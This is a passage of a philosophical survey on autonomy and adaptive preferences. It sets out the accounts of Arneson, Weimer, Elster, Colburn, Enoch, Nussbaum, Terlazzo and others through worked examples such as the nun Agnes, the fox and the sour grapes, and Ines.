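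Read very literally, the aggregative method absurdly implies that nobody is autonomous while asleep, since everyone is then incapable of critical review. Arneson describes its rival as allowing that someone "could be autonomous at this moment" although she is incapable of critical review at this moment. Agnes's vocation is still hers when she sleeps. The sensible reply is that she keeps the disposition for critical review, much as she keeps her knowledge of Latin, because she would respond to the evidence if somebody woke her. Alice, however, would be unable to give up heroin even when awake.

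### What this implies for upbringing

None of the three requirements concerns where a preference came from. This seems to imply that a preference need not be any less autonomous because its origin was unchosen, though that is an inference from Arneson's conditions. Suppose Agnes had devout parents and already wanted to be a nun at six. She did not choose that wish, and her parents probably encouraged it. But if she weighs the convent against nursing at twenty-six, and remains willing to reconsider afterwards, she meets all three requirements.

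*Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* (Copp, 2007) gives a good reason to welcome this result. Copp starts from the idea that an autonomous person governs her life by her values. If her culture, family and friends had not shaped those values, she might not have had any. Living in a society therefore seems to be a precondition of autonomy, which Copp finds ironic.

Arneson can also say what is wrong in Christman's example of the wife who stays with an abusive husband, and he doesn't have to investigate her childhood. She ignores anyone who gives her reasons to reconsider, so she lacks the disposition to review her plan. If she had listened to a neighbour who had left her own husband, thought about it for a month, and still decided to stay, the same upbringing would not by itself have counted against her. This verdict, which some people will think too lenient, applies to a different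 woman from the one in Christman's example, one whom the neighbour might have persuaded.

The first requirement may be too strict in another way. A man might take over his father's farm at nineteen because somebody had to, and still be there at fifty without ever having decided on a plan of life. He would sell the farm if it started to make his family miserable, and he sometimes wonders what else he might have done and concludes that he prefers farming. The requirement is easy to meet if those moments count as deciding on a plan through critical reflection, but otherwise many contented and open-minded people fail to live autonomously. Arneson's remark about sailing through life doesn't settle this, because it concerns the review of a plan that someone already has. It may be better to apply the account to single preferences, as Weimer does. The farmer's wish to keep farming can then be autonomous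 even though he has no plan for his life as a whole.

### Judging that one should stop, and stopping

Alice's case is also a problem for Arneson. She decided on her experiment through critical reflection, noticed the unexpected evidence, and reviewed her decision in light of it. She meets all three requirements, yet she has a craving she cannot get rid of. Arneson writes that an autonomous person's reflection is no "idle wheel" but has "a shaping power over her values, preferences, and conduct". This suggests that he would not count Alice's craving as autonomous, but his requirements do not cover her case.

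Weimer accounts for this by adding a second step. He holds that a preference is autonomous only if the person is disposed and able to review it rationally when unexpected evidence indicates the need, and able to give it up if the review leads her to judge that best. The second step comes from a condition Mele proposed in 1993, that someone keeps a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so. Mele left this condition out of the theory he published two years later. Weimer points out that the later theory cannot explain what is wrong with Alice, because her craving was produced by her judgment and did not bypass it.

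Mele's 1993 condition is too weak on its own. Weimer imagines another experimental addict, Beth (not the brainwashed philosopher of the same name). This Beth has exceptional willpower and access to good rehabilitation programmes, so she could give up heroin if she ever judged that she should. But she never will, because she is always either absorbed in a high or thinking about the next dose. If she tried to reflect, she would lose the thread or convince herself that she had everything under control. She passes Mele's test only because the drug prevents her from reaching a judgment she could act on. She has lost the disposition to review her plan, which Arneson requires.

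Weimer also corrects a detail in Arneson's statement that the autonomous person "never destroys her rational capacities" for reflection, which suggests that only deliberate destruction matters. Weimer replies that someone who loses those capacities in a car accident is no more able to maintain her preferences autonomously than someone who destroys her capacities on purpose. This must be right if autonomy is a kind of control, because the accident victim has lost just as much control, even though she is not to blame.

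Frankfurt's example of Martin Luther shows that a preference can be autonomous even if the person cannot give it up, so the simpler remedy of requiring that ability demands too much. When Luther told the imperial assembly at Worms that he could do no other, he was probably telling the truth, and few people would conclude that his convictions were not his own. But suppose that someone had shown him reliable evidence the evening before that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on a generation earlier. If Luther had been unable to take this in, or had seen its importance but been unable to adjust his views, we would begin to doubt that he governed himself in this matter. Weimer notes that the real Luther, if he made the famous declaration at all, reportedly said first that he would retract nothing unless Scripture or clear reason convinced him. That condition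 is close to a publicly announced review trigger.

Weimer treats Mele's devoted father in the same way. In a variation he takes from Mele, CIA agents convince the father that they will make sure his children flourish if he gets rid of his parental values, and destroy their lives if he doesn't. His love for his children now gives him a decisive reason to get rid of that love. Weimer holds that if the father cannot see this reason, or sees it but cannot act on it, he has lost autonomous control over his love and it controls him.

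This is less convincing than the verdict on Luther. Weimer requires the ability to act on a review even if the occasion never arises, and very few parents could stop loving their children if the CIA demanded it. The awkward consequence is that almost all parents' love fails the test. One could avoid this by distinguishing two kinds of reason for giving up a preference. The evidence about the translator suggests that Luther's beliefs are false, whereas the CIA's threat makes the father's love dangerous without suggesting that his children do not deserve it. It seems enough for autonomy that a person can respond to reasons of the first kind. That still gives the right result about Alice, since she has learned that heroin is worse for her than she thought.

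Arneson's remark about conduct raises the question of whether an autonomous person must be able to act on her preferences. Weimer thinks so, and suspects that Arneson would agree. He discusses Mele's example of a soldier left totally paralysed and unable to communicate by a battle wound, who still thinks clearly about how he ought to lead his life. Weimer holds that the soldier has lost much of his autonomy along with his control over his life. Christman would say that the soldier has lost his freedom but kept his autonomy, which is the more natural description if we distinguish freedom from autonomy as the first section did. This disagreement matters little to whether preferences are a person's own, because even on Weimer's view the soldier's values are as much his as before.

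Weimer later calls the readiness to review one's preferences evidence-responsiveness. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues adopt the term and illustrate it with a less dramatic case from Blöser and colleagues (2010). Pat, who is seventy, has believed since his youth that children can flourish only if their parents are married. His son's children were born out of wedlock and are flourishing in a stable home, but Pat is unable to reconsider his belief. He acquired it in an unobjectionable way, and it fits with everything else he values. Niker and colleagues take the case to show that there are two kinds of critical reflection and that autonomy requires both. Pat can examine a belief in light of his other attitudes, but not in light of new experience.

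### Who should set the trigger?

Weimer would drop Arneson's self-set trigger. He imagines that Alice, who does not trust her own judgment while she is on heroin, decides to reconsider the experiment only if her husband asks her to. On Arneson's account, his request is her trigger, and she needs to review that trigger only if evidence casts doubt on her decision to rely on him. For example, she might learn that he has become an addict himself, or that he is planning a divorce and means to use her addiction against her in a custody battle.

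Suppose she learns instead that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought. Her husband is as competent and well-meaning as before, so this isn't direct evidence about whether to trust him. If the danger gives her no reason to review her trigger, Arneson has to count her desire for heroin as autonomous for as long as her husband says nothing, which is implausible. If it does give her a reason, Weimer argues, this can only be because a good husband would now ask her to reconsider. But that just means the danger is a reason to review her desire for heroin. Weimer concludes that we should ask directly whether the evidence indicates a need to review the desire, without considering the trigger.

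Arneson can reply that Alice chose her trigger for an experiment she believed was fairly safe. It can be sensible to leave a small risk to someone else's judgment but reckless to leave a large one, so the news undermines her reason for choosing that trigger even if her husband is a saint. The doctor's news bears on Agnes's three years in much the same way. But this reply brings Arneson close to Weimer. If Alice must review her trigger whenever the evidence shows that she misjudged the stakes, then the evidence determines when she should think again in the cases that matter most.

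Still, the person's own decision should count for something, because people differ in how much they value constancy. One sister may think a vow is worth keeping through ten years of dry prayer, while another gives it three, and it would be odd to call the first less autonomous for being steadfast. Weimer does not say what the objective standard of evidence is, but he allows it to vary with the person and the preference. Tasting a new flavour of ice cream may be a reason to review one's preferences in ice cream, though hardly one's morals, and it is no reason for someone who already knows the flavour. Luther could dismiss a familiar argument for indulgences without thinking about it again because he had considered and rejected it years earlier, but a less learned reformer hearing it for the first time might have to stop and think.

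This explains why Agnes need not reconsider during her first winter, but it does not quite explain the difference between the two sisters, who may have expected the same hardships. To explain that, we would have to say that when a person ought to reconsider depends partly on her considered decision not to change her mind easily. Weimer's view allows for this. The trigger then remains part of the account as a strong reason to wait, which serious enough news can outweigh.

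### When the shaping extends to the evidence

People who shape what someone wants can also shape what she hears, what she treats as evidence, and how much evidence she needs before she reconsiders. If they do this thoroughly, she may never find a reason to change her mind, even if she is sincerely willing to.

The simplest method is to control the information. Mele describes a king, George, who wants above all to do what is best for his kingdom and learns about its condition only from his advisers. They feed him false reports so that his laws will enrich them, and then tell him the laws are working. Mele concludes that George is not ruling autonomously, because his ignorance gives him no control over whether he succeeds. Weimer objects that this would also rule out a fourteenth-century alchemist who reads everything available, reasons carefully, and has no chance of turning lead into gold.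 The alchemist is directing his own efforts, even though they are hopeless. On Weimer's view, a person needs access to information that would let her form a plan she rationally considers promising, even if the plan would not work.

Weimer is right about the alchemist, but that doesn't make him right that George can also rule autonomously. Nobody is using the alchemist's ignorance, whereas George's advisers chose what he would believe so that he would do what they wanted. On Garnett's account in *The Autonomous Life*, this difference is decisive. He holds that a person is autonomous simply to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills, and he values critical reflection because it makes this more difficult. By that measure, George has very little autonomy as a ruler, and so does a nun whose superiors burn her letters. Arneson's requirements do not explain what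 is wrong in the nun's case, because she is still as ready as ever to respond to the evidence available to her, and the evidence in the letters never becomes available. But Garnett's account seems to explain little about Alice's case, since a craving for heroin that nobody exploits does not subject her to anyone's will. Each account seems to describe a different way of losing control of one's life.

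A second method is to shape how a person weighs evidence once she has it. Niker and colleagues describe a model from neuroscience in which a decision is like a point that moves as information comes in, until it reaches one of several boundaries, each representing an option. The further away a boundary is, the more evidence it takes to reach it, and a person's existing attitudes help to determine the distances. When Pat considers his son's choice, he effectively starts at the "reject" boundary, so new evidence can't change his decision unless that boundary moves. But the same mechanism lets a well-informed person dismiss nonsense quickly. Upbringing affects how everyone weighs evidence to some extent, so if any such influence were enough to defeat autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

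Arneson's last requirement helps to identify the influences that do defeat autonomy. One example is the girl whose parents taught her that doubts come from the devil. The better the argument against her faith, the more certain she becomes that the devil is behind it, and the more firmly she holds to her faith. No amount of evidence could reach her trigger. Nor would she review the trigger itself, since she would attribute any argument for doing so to the devil too. She may sincerely say that she would change her mind if she had a good reason, but she lacks the disposition Arneson requires. Because the standard for reviewing a trigger is objective, her parents cannot make her autonomous by persuading her that nothing would ever count as evidence.

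The objection is harder to answer when the desires that were shaped are basic ones. Weimer's examples all involve evidence that matters by the person's own standards. Luther cared about what Scripture really said, and the father cares about his children. Pat wants his grandchildren to flourish and believes, wrongly, that they can do so only if their parents are married. If Pat instead wanted the parents to be married for its own sake, he could admit that the children were thriving and still wish for a wedding, and no fact about the children would show that he was mistaken. Being ready to respond to evidence helps a person detect desires that rest on false beliefs, but it helps much less in detecting a basic desire that someone else has planted.

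Experience has some influence on basic desires, as the ice cream example shows. A woman whose family taught her to value obedience above everything might run her cousin's shop for a month and find that she loves making decisions. But whether she treats this as a discovery about herself or a weakness to resist depends on her other values, which her family also shaped. Arneson's account can count her later choices as her own if her family left her able to take the discovery seriously, but if they taught her to be ashamed of it, she is in much the same position as the girl who fears the devil.

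A brainwasher could go further and give his victim new basic values while leaving her completely open-minded about the facts. Weimer admits that such a victim may well pass his test. He therefore treats autonomous maintenance as necessary but not sufficient for autonomy, and expects to add a condition on how the preference developed. He can hardly avoid this, because the test depends only on what a person is now disposed and able to do, so Ann and her brainwashed twin must both pass or both fail.

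Arneson's first requirement concerns something that happened in the past, so it may fill the gap, depending on what it means to decide on a plan through critical reflection. If it is enough to reflect on one's values and endorse them, Mele's Beth meets the requirement the morning she wakes up brainwashed, and Arneson cannot distinguish her from Ann. A stricter and more natural reading is that she decides on a plan only if her reflection settles how she will live. The dean had already settled that while she slept, so on this reading Beth is not autonomous when she wakes up, though she can become so later if she reconsiders her devotion while she is able to give it up.

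The stricter reading does not disqualify values that people acquire in early childhood. Agnes's parents gave her a wish to be a nun before she was old enough to make any plans, so they did not overrule a decision of hers. By the time she reflected on the wish, she had spent three years nursing, had a friend who had left the convent, and had some idea of what marriage would be like. A girl who grows up knowing only one way of life has little to compare it with, so even if she is willing to change her mind, she is unlikely to come across anything that would change it.

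## Are preferences that fit narrow options less a person's own?

Narrow options can also make a person stop wanting things she once wanted. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is named after a fable. A fox wants some grapes, finds that it can't reach them, and declares them sour, although the grapes haven't changed.

Elster held that the fox's new preference is not autonomous. Later philosophers have disagreed about why, and some deny that adapting one's preferences is a problem. Arneson used his own variant of the fable to raise a separate question, whether the fox benefits from getting what it now wants.

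### What happened to the fox

Elster used "adaptive preference" narrowly, for a preference that limited options change without the person's control or awareness. If the fox had tasted a grape and spat it out, it would have learned something about grapes. If a rival had hypnotised it into disliking them, that would have been manipulation, which requires someone who intends the change. If it had admitted that the grapes were out of reach and set about acquiring a taste for blackberries, that would have been character planning, which Elster thought good for autonomy. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum notes in *Women and Human Development* that Elster also distinguished adaptation from wishful thinking, which changes how someone sees her situation but not what she wants.

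The fable illustrates that last distinction awkwardly, since the fox seems to have acquired a false belief about how the grapes taste. The philosopher David Enoch (2020) has a sensible answer in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. That the grapes are out of reach gives the fox a reason to hope they are sour, but no evidence that they are. The fox's preference rests on a belief that itself adapted to the fox's options, so we can still call the preference adaptive.

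Enoch also points out that whether a preference is adaptive depends on which options are being compared. Suppose a teenager would most like to compose great music, would next like to be a philosopher, and would least like to be a lawyer. She finds out that she has too little talent to compose and chooses philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law has not adapted to anything, because she had it all along. She has an adaptive preference only if she now prefers philosophy to composing, even if she could have been a great composer. Similarly, a fox that walks off to find something else to eat, but still thinks the grapes look delicious, has not adapted its preferences.

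The difference between accepting a limited option and no longer wanting anything else matters a good deal when people live under oppression. A woman in a polygamous community may agree to become a man's third wife because the only alternative is to stay single among neighbours who despise single women. If she would much rather have a husband to herself, she is choosing the better of two bad options, and her preferences are as much her own as anyone's. An observer may be unable to tell her apart from a woman who has stopped wanting anything else.

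### Elster's tests

Adaptation and character planning both bring what a person wants into line with what she can have, so Elster needed a way to tell them apart. The British philosopher Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three proposals in *Sour Grapes* and rejects them all. The first is that adaptation is a "purely causal process", but character planning presumably has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but many harmless preferences also form unconsciously, since hardly anyone deliberately forms a wish for dinner or sleep.

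The third proposal is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while higher-order desires guide character planning. Colburn tests this with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife wants to have only obedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Because a higher-order desire caused the change, Elster would have to call this character planning. But she may have come to want obedient desires only because her society had no place for an independent-minded woman, in which case the higher-order desire is itself an adaptive preference.

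Elster also offered a more practical test. If someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. He suggested measuring a person's autonomy by the number of things she wants to do but is not free to do, since these show that she has not trimmed her wants to fit her options. Nussbaum replies that people often do well to trim them. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea, and she herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. A short man who gives up his dream of basketball stardom has adjusted to what he is not free to do, much as the fox did, and few people would urge him to keep yearning for it.

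Elster's test also rules out the influence of necessity in cases where it should not. The wife in Christman's example wants to stay and is free to leave, so by this test necessity cannot have shaped her wish. But she acquired the wish years earlier, in a society that offered women nothing else, and that lack of options may have shaped it. The test misses this possibility because it covers only her current options.

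Another of Elster's contrasts fails for a similar reason. He thought that learning tends to change preferences permanently, whereas adaptive preferences change back when circumstances do, as when someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving. This contrast doesn't help with a woman who has lived under the same restrictions since birth, because she has no earlier preference to go back to. Nussbaum observes that most of the interesting cases involving women are lifelong.

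A larger difficulty is that Elster never said what autonomy is. He treated it as "a mere residual", what remains after we set aside the desires that suspicious mechanisms produced. As Colburn says, this is circular, because we need some idea of autonomy to know which mechanisms are suspicious. Each later account is an attempt to break the circle by explaining what is wrong in the fox's case, or in the case of people in a worse position than the fox.

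### An influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person need not have reflected on her values, provided she would endorse them if she did. But her reflection must also be independent, and covert influence prevents this. He calls an influence covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she is unaware that it does.

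His example, taken from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. In the interval the audience wants ice cream, and everyone believes they want it because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, the frames can't remain the whole explanation of their desire. They either find their own reasons for wanting an ice cream or disown the desire, which becomes an unwelcome craving.

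The fox is in the same position as the audience. It couldn't keep thinking the grapes were sour if it knew it thought so only because it couldn't reach them. But a fox cultivating a taste for blackberries can know exactly what it is doing and why. Colburn can therefore clearly distinguish adaptation from character planning without treating hunger or sleepiness as undermining autonomy, since people still feel hungry when they know why they do. He also allows that someone might openly decide to change her tastes and then hire an expert in covert techniques to do it for her.

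Some preferences, however, seem to have adapted to a person's options and yet persist after the person learns how they formed. The philosopher who once hoped to compose might say at thirty that she lost interest because she was no good at it, and that she doesn't miss it. She has no argument against a composer's life, but she doesn't disown her indifference either. Colburn could say that such a preference is not really adaptive, and in the philosopher's case that reply seems harmless enough.

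Saying the same of Jayamma, one of the Indian women Nussbaum describes, is less comfortable. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where the women did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she knew this was how things were and would be, and she didn't waste energy wishing for anything else. This explanation could be true without anyone hiding it from her. Colburn claims that independence requires the absence of covert influence but leaves open whether it requires more, so Jayamma's case does not refute him. But if her acquiescence is not fully her own, the reason must be something other than concealment.

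### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch's main example is a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She fully approves of doing this, and none of her higher-order desires conflicts with it. On Frankfurt's account, this harmony makes her more autonomous, but to Enoch it seems to show how far the oppression has gone. He therefore proposes that a preference is less autonomous if it was shaped, in the appropriate way, by injustice towards the person who holds it.

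This criticism does not apply to the fox in the original fable. Its change of heart may be irrational, but nobody treated it unjustly. Suppose instead that the fox had a right to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop moved them for the sake of his story. If the fox then stopped wanting them, Enoch would say that its new preference was not autonomous.

Enoch adds "in the appropriate way" because injustice can produce a preference more or less by accident. Suppose a kidnapper keeps a man for years in a room that happens to contain a piano. The man comes to love playing it, and still plays after his release. The kidnapping caused this preference, but the injustice of it seems to have been irrelevant, since a long convalescence in the same room might have had the same effect. Enoch admits he cannot say exactly what separates this man from the woman who starves herself, and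 relies on us to recognise the difference. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more serious the injustice, and the larger its part in forming the preference, the less autonomous the preference is.

A preference with an unjust origin can still become a person's own if she later endorses it, perhaps after coming to understand how she acquired it, as long as the same injustice doesn't lead her to endorse it. Similarly, Mele's Beth might gradually take ownership of the values that the dean gave her.

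Enoch's account has trouble with people who have adapted in the same way for different reasons. Suppose two valleys lose their only road, one to a landslide and the other to a landowner who closes it illegally. In both valleys the young people gradually and unconsciously lose all interest in leaving. The landowner has wronged the people in the second valley, but it is hard to see why that makes their contentment less their own than their neighbours'. Enoch can reply that injustice is only one source of an autonomy deficit, and that something else may be wrong in the first valley. But whatever is wrong there is presumably wrong in the second valley too, so the injustice may mainly explain why the people in the second valley have a complaint against somebody.

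A different problem arises when injustice gives someone a preference that we admire. A university turns a young woman away because of her sex, and from that day she cares more about equality than anything else. Unlike in the case of the man with the piano, the injustice shaped her commitment precisely because it was an injustice. Yet it would be strange to conclude that her commitment is not fully hers. Enoch could say that she has made it her own, but it seems to have been hers from the first day, before she had time to examine it.

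He considers a related worry that, on a demanding theory of justice, nearly everyone's preferences would turn out to be less than fully autonomous. He finds this sad but not implausible, and regards it as a worry about politics rather than about his theory. That answer is fair if the injustices did limit what people came to want. It doesn't help with the woman the university rejected, because the rejection expanded what she wanted.

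### What people have a right to expect

In Nussbaum's account, whether a habituated preference counts depends on what it is for. She lists central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished, being safe from assault and taking part in political life. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, quotes her as writing that a habituated preference not to have an item on the list "will not count in the social choice function", but an equally habituated preference to have it will count.

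Vasanti, another woman Nussbaum describes, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She hated the abuse but thought of it as part of women's lot in life. She eventually left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma's preferences had adapted more deeply. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework, and this did not strike her as wrong. Vasanti seems a little freer than Jayamma because she at least wanted the abuse to stop, but neither woman saw herself as having rights that other people were violating.

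Adaptation can also affect how people judge their own bodies. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had not considered themselves malnourished until a government programme persuaded them that they were. She also cites a 1944 survey that the economist Amartya Sen often discussed. In that survey, taken near Calcutta the year after the great Bengal famine, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care.

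Nussbaum argues for looking at the content of preferences because psychology alone can't separate the cases we care about. A serf who no longer aspires to political equality and a short man who no longer aspires to play basketball may have adjusted in exactly the same way. She argues that if we regret only the serf's adjustment, this is because people have a right to political equality but not to a career in basketball. This is a strong argument against Elster, and it also counts against Colburn's view, since the short man's adjustment may have been just as covert as the serf's.

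It is less clear that a preference's content determines whether it is a person's own. Enoch offers two kinds of counterexample. Unjust means could give someone better preferences. If Jayamma were brainwashed into demanding equal pay, her new preference would have excellent content, but it wouldn't be hers. And a woman might go hungry for her husband's sake simply because she loves him, in a society where nobody expects wives to do so. That may be unwise, but it could still be her own decision. Nussbaum can accept both points because she is asking which preferences should guide a society's basic political principles, and a preference that is entirely a person's own can still be a bad guide to those principles.

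The American philosopher Rosa Terlazzo makes an objection to Nussbaum's list of capabilities that does concern politics. She distinguishes two ways of respecting people: letting them act on their convictions and recognising them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum provides for the first, because she wants governments to give people capabilities without requiring their use, so a woman with plenty to eat may still fast. But a state that adopts the list as an account of what makes a life fully human tells anyone who thoughtfully rejects an item that she is wrong about her own life.

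Nussbaum never gives an exact definition of an adaptive preference, but her view, as Terlazzo reconstructs it, could be unfair to people who have been deprived. Suppose a woman who never had any schooling believes that girls should not go to school. Later she gets a real chance to study, thinks about it for years, and doesn't change her mind. On Terlazzo's reconstruction, her preference remains adaptive unless she comes to value education. Another woman, whose parents sent her to good schools, might reach the same conclusion, and the state would treat her as an authority on her own good. The first woman, already deprived of schooling, would also be denied that authority.

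Nussbaum has a partial reply, since she doesn't rely on the list alone. She also thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh were glad of the changes in their lives and would not have chosen to go back. This is good evidence that the list reflects what most people want once they have tried it. But she can't use it to answer an objection on behalf of the occasional person who has tried it and would go back.

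### The options a person had

Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, sets standards for the options available to a person, but not for the option she ends up preferring. The person needs alternatives that are valuable and live, meaning that she could really have taken them up. If she had them, even a preference that everyone else finds demeaning can be autonomous. The woman who opposes schooling for girls can therefore become an authority on her own good without changing her mind.

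In her earlier paper, Terlazzo suggested that the standard examples of adaptive preferences are all preferences that people would be very unlikely to want to keep if they reflected on them in better circumstances. On this view, a list like Nussbaum's is still useful as a list of warning signs. A woman who has never had enough to eat or learned to read has probably not had much chance to work out what she wants.

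These two ideas can give different answers. Suppose a girl in a poor village must either marry at fifteen or enter a convent. She chooses the convent, and would have chosen it even over medical school and a happy marriage. Her options were terrible, but they did not influence her vocation. Under a strict requirement of good options, she is not sufficiently autonomous, but she passes the earlier test because she would keep her preference in better circumstances.

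The earlier test seems more accurate in this case, but it is hard to apply to anyone whose preferences are less fixed. If the girl had grown up in a city with every advantage, the city would have shaped her as thoroughly as the village did. It is not obvious why we should use the wishes she would have had there to judge which of her actual wishes are her own.

Someone also has to decide which alternatives are valuable. People who believe that marriage and the convent are the only decent lives for a woman will say that the village offered her enough. Terlazzo has to disagree with them, so she can't avoid controversial judgments about value altogether. But she can tell villagers that their daughters need more choices without telling a thoughtful nun that she is mistaken about her own good.

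### Does it matter that a preference adapted?

In "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), the philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that adaptation itself does not explain why some adaptive preferences seem to deserve less weight than others. Some other feature explains it, and that feature would matter just as much in a preference that had not adapted. For instance, if the widows near Calcutta thought they were well when they were ill, they were wrong about their health, and the mistake would have been just as serious if it had come from an incompetent doctor.

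The rival accounts give Dorsey considerable support. The cinema audience is covertly influenced even though nobody has limited its options, and injustice can shape preferences in many ways besides narrowing options. Adaptation is still worth looking for, because narrow options often come with false beliefs, low self-respect and bad treatment. But this makes adaptation a symptom of these problems, which Dorsey could accept.

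The American philosopher Donald Bruckner went further in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009). He defined an adaptive preference broadly, as one "regimented in response to an agent's set of feasible options", and argued that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguished these from irrational ones by whether the person endorses them. He also held that people should give adaptive preferences the same role as any others when deciding what to do.

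Enoch agrees with part of this. Pursuing the second-best option as if it were the best can be very useful, and under oppression it may be a way of surviving. But he thinks it is also irrational in one way. The would-be composer has a reason to stop wanting to compose, because the wish will make her miserable, but that doesn't show that composing is less worthwhile than she thought. He compares her to someone who believes that the number of stars is even because a rich man has offered to pay her to believe it. He adds that this sort of irrationality doesn't make a preference any less a person's own.

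Bruckner's criterion gives a sensible answer about the composer, who can look back on her change of heart and approve of it. It does worse with the woman who starves herself, because she also approves of what she does. If the brainwashed prisoner's approval doesn't show that a preference is the prisoner's own, we also need to know how the woman came to approve of starving herself.

Elizabeth Barnes, an American philosopher who works on disability, has a different objection. Many disabled people say that they are happy as they are and don't wish to be otherwise, and other people often dismiss this as an adaptive preference. In "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes argues that we can treat a deaf woman's satisfaction with her deafness as sour grapes only if we already believe that it would be better for her to hear, so the label can't give us a reason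 to believe this. The label also encourages people to ignore her testimony, although she knows much more than they do about being deaf.

Barnes does not deny that people sometimes adapt to bad conditions, and trusting their reports too much is also a danger. *Disability, rationality, and justice* points out that people routinely come to terms with mistreatment and deprivation, so if we took every report of satisfaction at face value, we might never notice some injustices. The paper concludes that we should consider people's own assessments but not treat them as decisive.

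People can get used to a condition without coming to prefer it. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton for research on people with permanent colostomies, who use a bag because surgeons have rerouted the bowel. Their well-being is higher than they had expected, and higher than that of people with temporary colostomies, but they would still prefer to live without one. A deaf woman who says she would refuse a cure is expressing a preference for her condition, and the fact that people get used to things is not enough to explain that preference away. If she has been deaf since birth, she may never have wanted to hear, and so may have had no such wish to give up, as the fox gave up its wish for the grapes.

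Doctors face this problem when a patient's choice seems to reflect low expectations. *First among equals?* argues that it is very hard to find a principled line between normal preferences and inappropriately adaptive ones, especially a line that clinicians could use. It concludes that it is therefore difficult to call inappropriately adaptive preferences straightforwardly non-autonomous. A distinction can exist even if it is hard to apply, but the difficulty is a good reason not to treat the label "adaptive" as a diagnosis.

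### A woman who prefers housework

At eighteen, Ines wanted to be an electrician. Her country barred women from paid work, so she kept house for her family instead. The ban infuriated her at first. Over the years, without noticing the change, she came to see paid work as dreary and housework as the better life. She is now forty, the ban is still in force, and she says she would stay at home even if an electrician's job were open to her. Her preference is therefore adaptive in the strict sense, since she prefers housework even to the job she was denied and is not merely choosing the best option left to her.

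| Account | Is her preference less her own? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Yes | She unconsciously ran down what she could not have |
| Colburn | Yes, if it depends on her not knowing that the ban explains it | Covert influence would mean that she did not decide for herself |
| Enoch | Yes, unless she has since made it her own | The ban wronged her and shaped what she wants |
| Nussbaum | Not simply because she prefers housework, but a habituated wish not to have the right to work should carry no political weight | People are entitled to seek work on equal terms, whether or not they take it |
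| Terlazzo | Yes, for now | She has not had good alternatives that she could take up |
| Dorsey | Not because it adapted | Only some further fault in the preference could count against it |
| Bruckner | No, if she endorses it on reflection | Adaptive preferences can be rational and worth pursuing |

Barnes's argument is a warning about evidence, so it doesn't by itself settle whether Ines's preference is her own. But it applies to anyone who meets Ines without knowing her history. Many women with good careers open to them prefer to keep house, so her preference alone isn't evidence that she has adapted to narrow options.

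Now suppose the government lifts the ban and a firm offers Ines an apprenticeship. She takes it for three months, finds that she is quite good at the work, and goes back to keeping house. By then she knows that the ban first turned her against the trade, but she says she still prefers keeping house. Her preference now passes Elster's freedom test and meets the conditions set by Colburn, Terlazzo and Bruckner. It also meets Enoch's, if the old injustice is not what makes her endorse it. Nussbaum does not object to her choice as long as she values the right she has decided not to use.

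If Ines had refused even to visit the firm because she had learned to think that decent women don't do such work, the end of the ban would have changed much less. She would have been allowed to do the work but unable to consider it seriously. She would also have lacked the readiness to reconsider that Arneson's standard requires, which she showed in the original example by accepting the apprenticeship.

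## Does the origin of a desire affect how good it is to satisfy it?

Ines came to prefer housework under a law that barred women from paid work. We could decide whether this preference is now her own and still not know whether keeping house is good for her. In "Desire Formation and Human Good" (2006), Arneson asked what makes one way of forming desires better than another for the person who ends up with them. He argued that we can't answer this without supposing that some things are more worth wanting than others.

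He was arguing against the desire-satisfaction view, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person's basic desires are satisfied. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. If a woman wants her estranged brother to recover from an illness, his recovery satisfies her desire even if she never hears of it. The view is attractive because it makes a person's good depend on what she cares about, so nobody has to decide whether opera is better than football. But this also makes it hard to say what is wrong with caring about something worthless.

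### Cheap tastes

On the desire-satisfaction view, a person's life goes well when what happens matches what she wants, so she can improve it by changing either her circumstances or her desires. A man who owns a rowing boat and longs for a yacht would be better off if somebody gave him the yacht. On this view, he would be equally well off if he came to long just as strongly for a rowing boat instead.

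The American philosopher John Rawls, in *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), expressed this idea in a formula adapted from the economist Kenneth Arrow:

w = u(x, y)

Here w is a person's well-being, understood as her overall satisfaction. The list x describes her circumstances, such as her property, rights and opportunities, and y describes the person herself, including her abilities, final ends and desires. She can raise w by changing x, for instance by earning more, or by changing y, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either method. Rawls thought that a society organised around maximising satisfaction would need everyone to share a single ranking of all combinations of x and y. Its citizens would have to agree, for example, on whether it is better to be a shepherd with a shepherd's desires or a struggling composer with a composer's.

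Philosophers who write about equality have worried a lot about expensive tastes. Rawls imagines one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. A cheap taste is a desire that someone can easily satisfy with the means she has. If satisfaction is all that matters and the two people's desires are equally strong, the wine lover has a reason to develop cheaper tastes.

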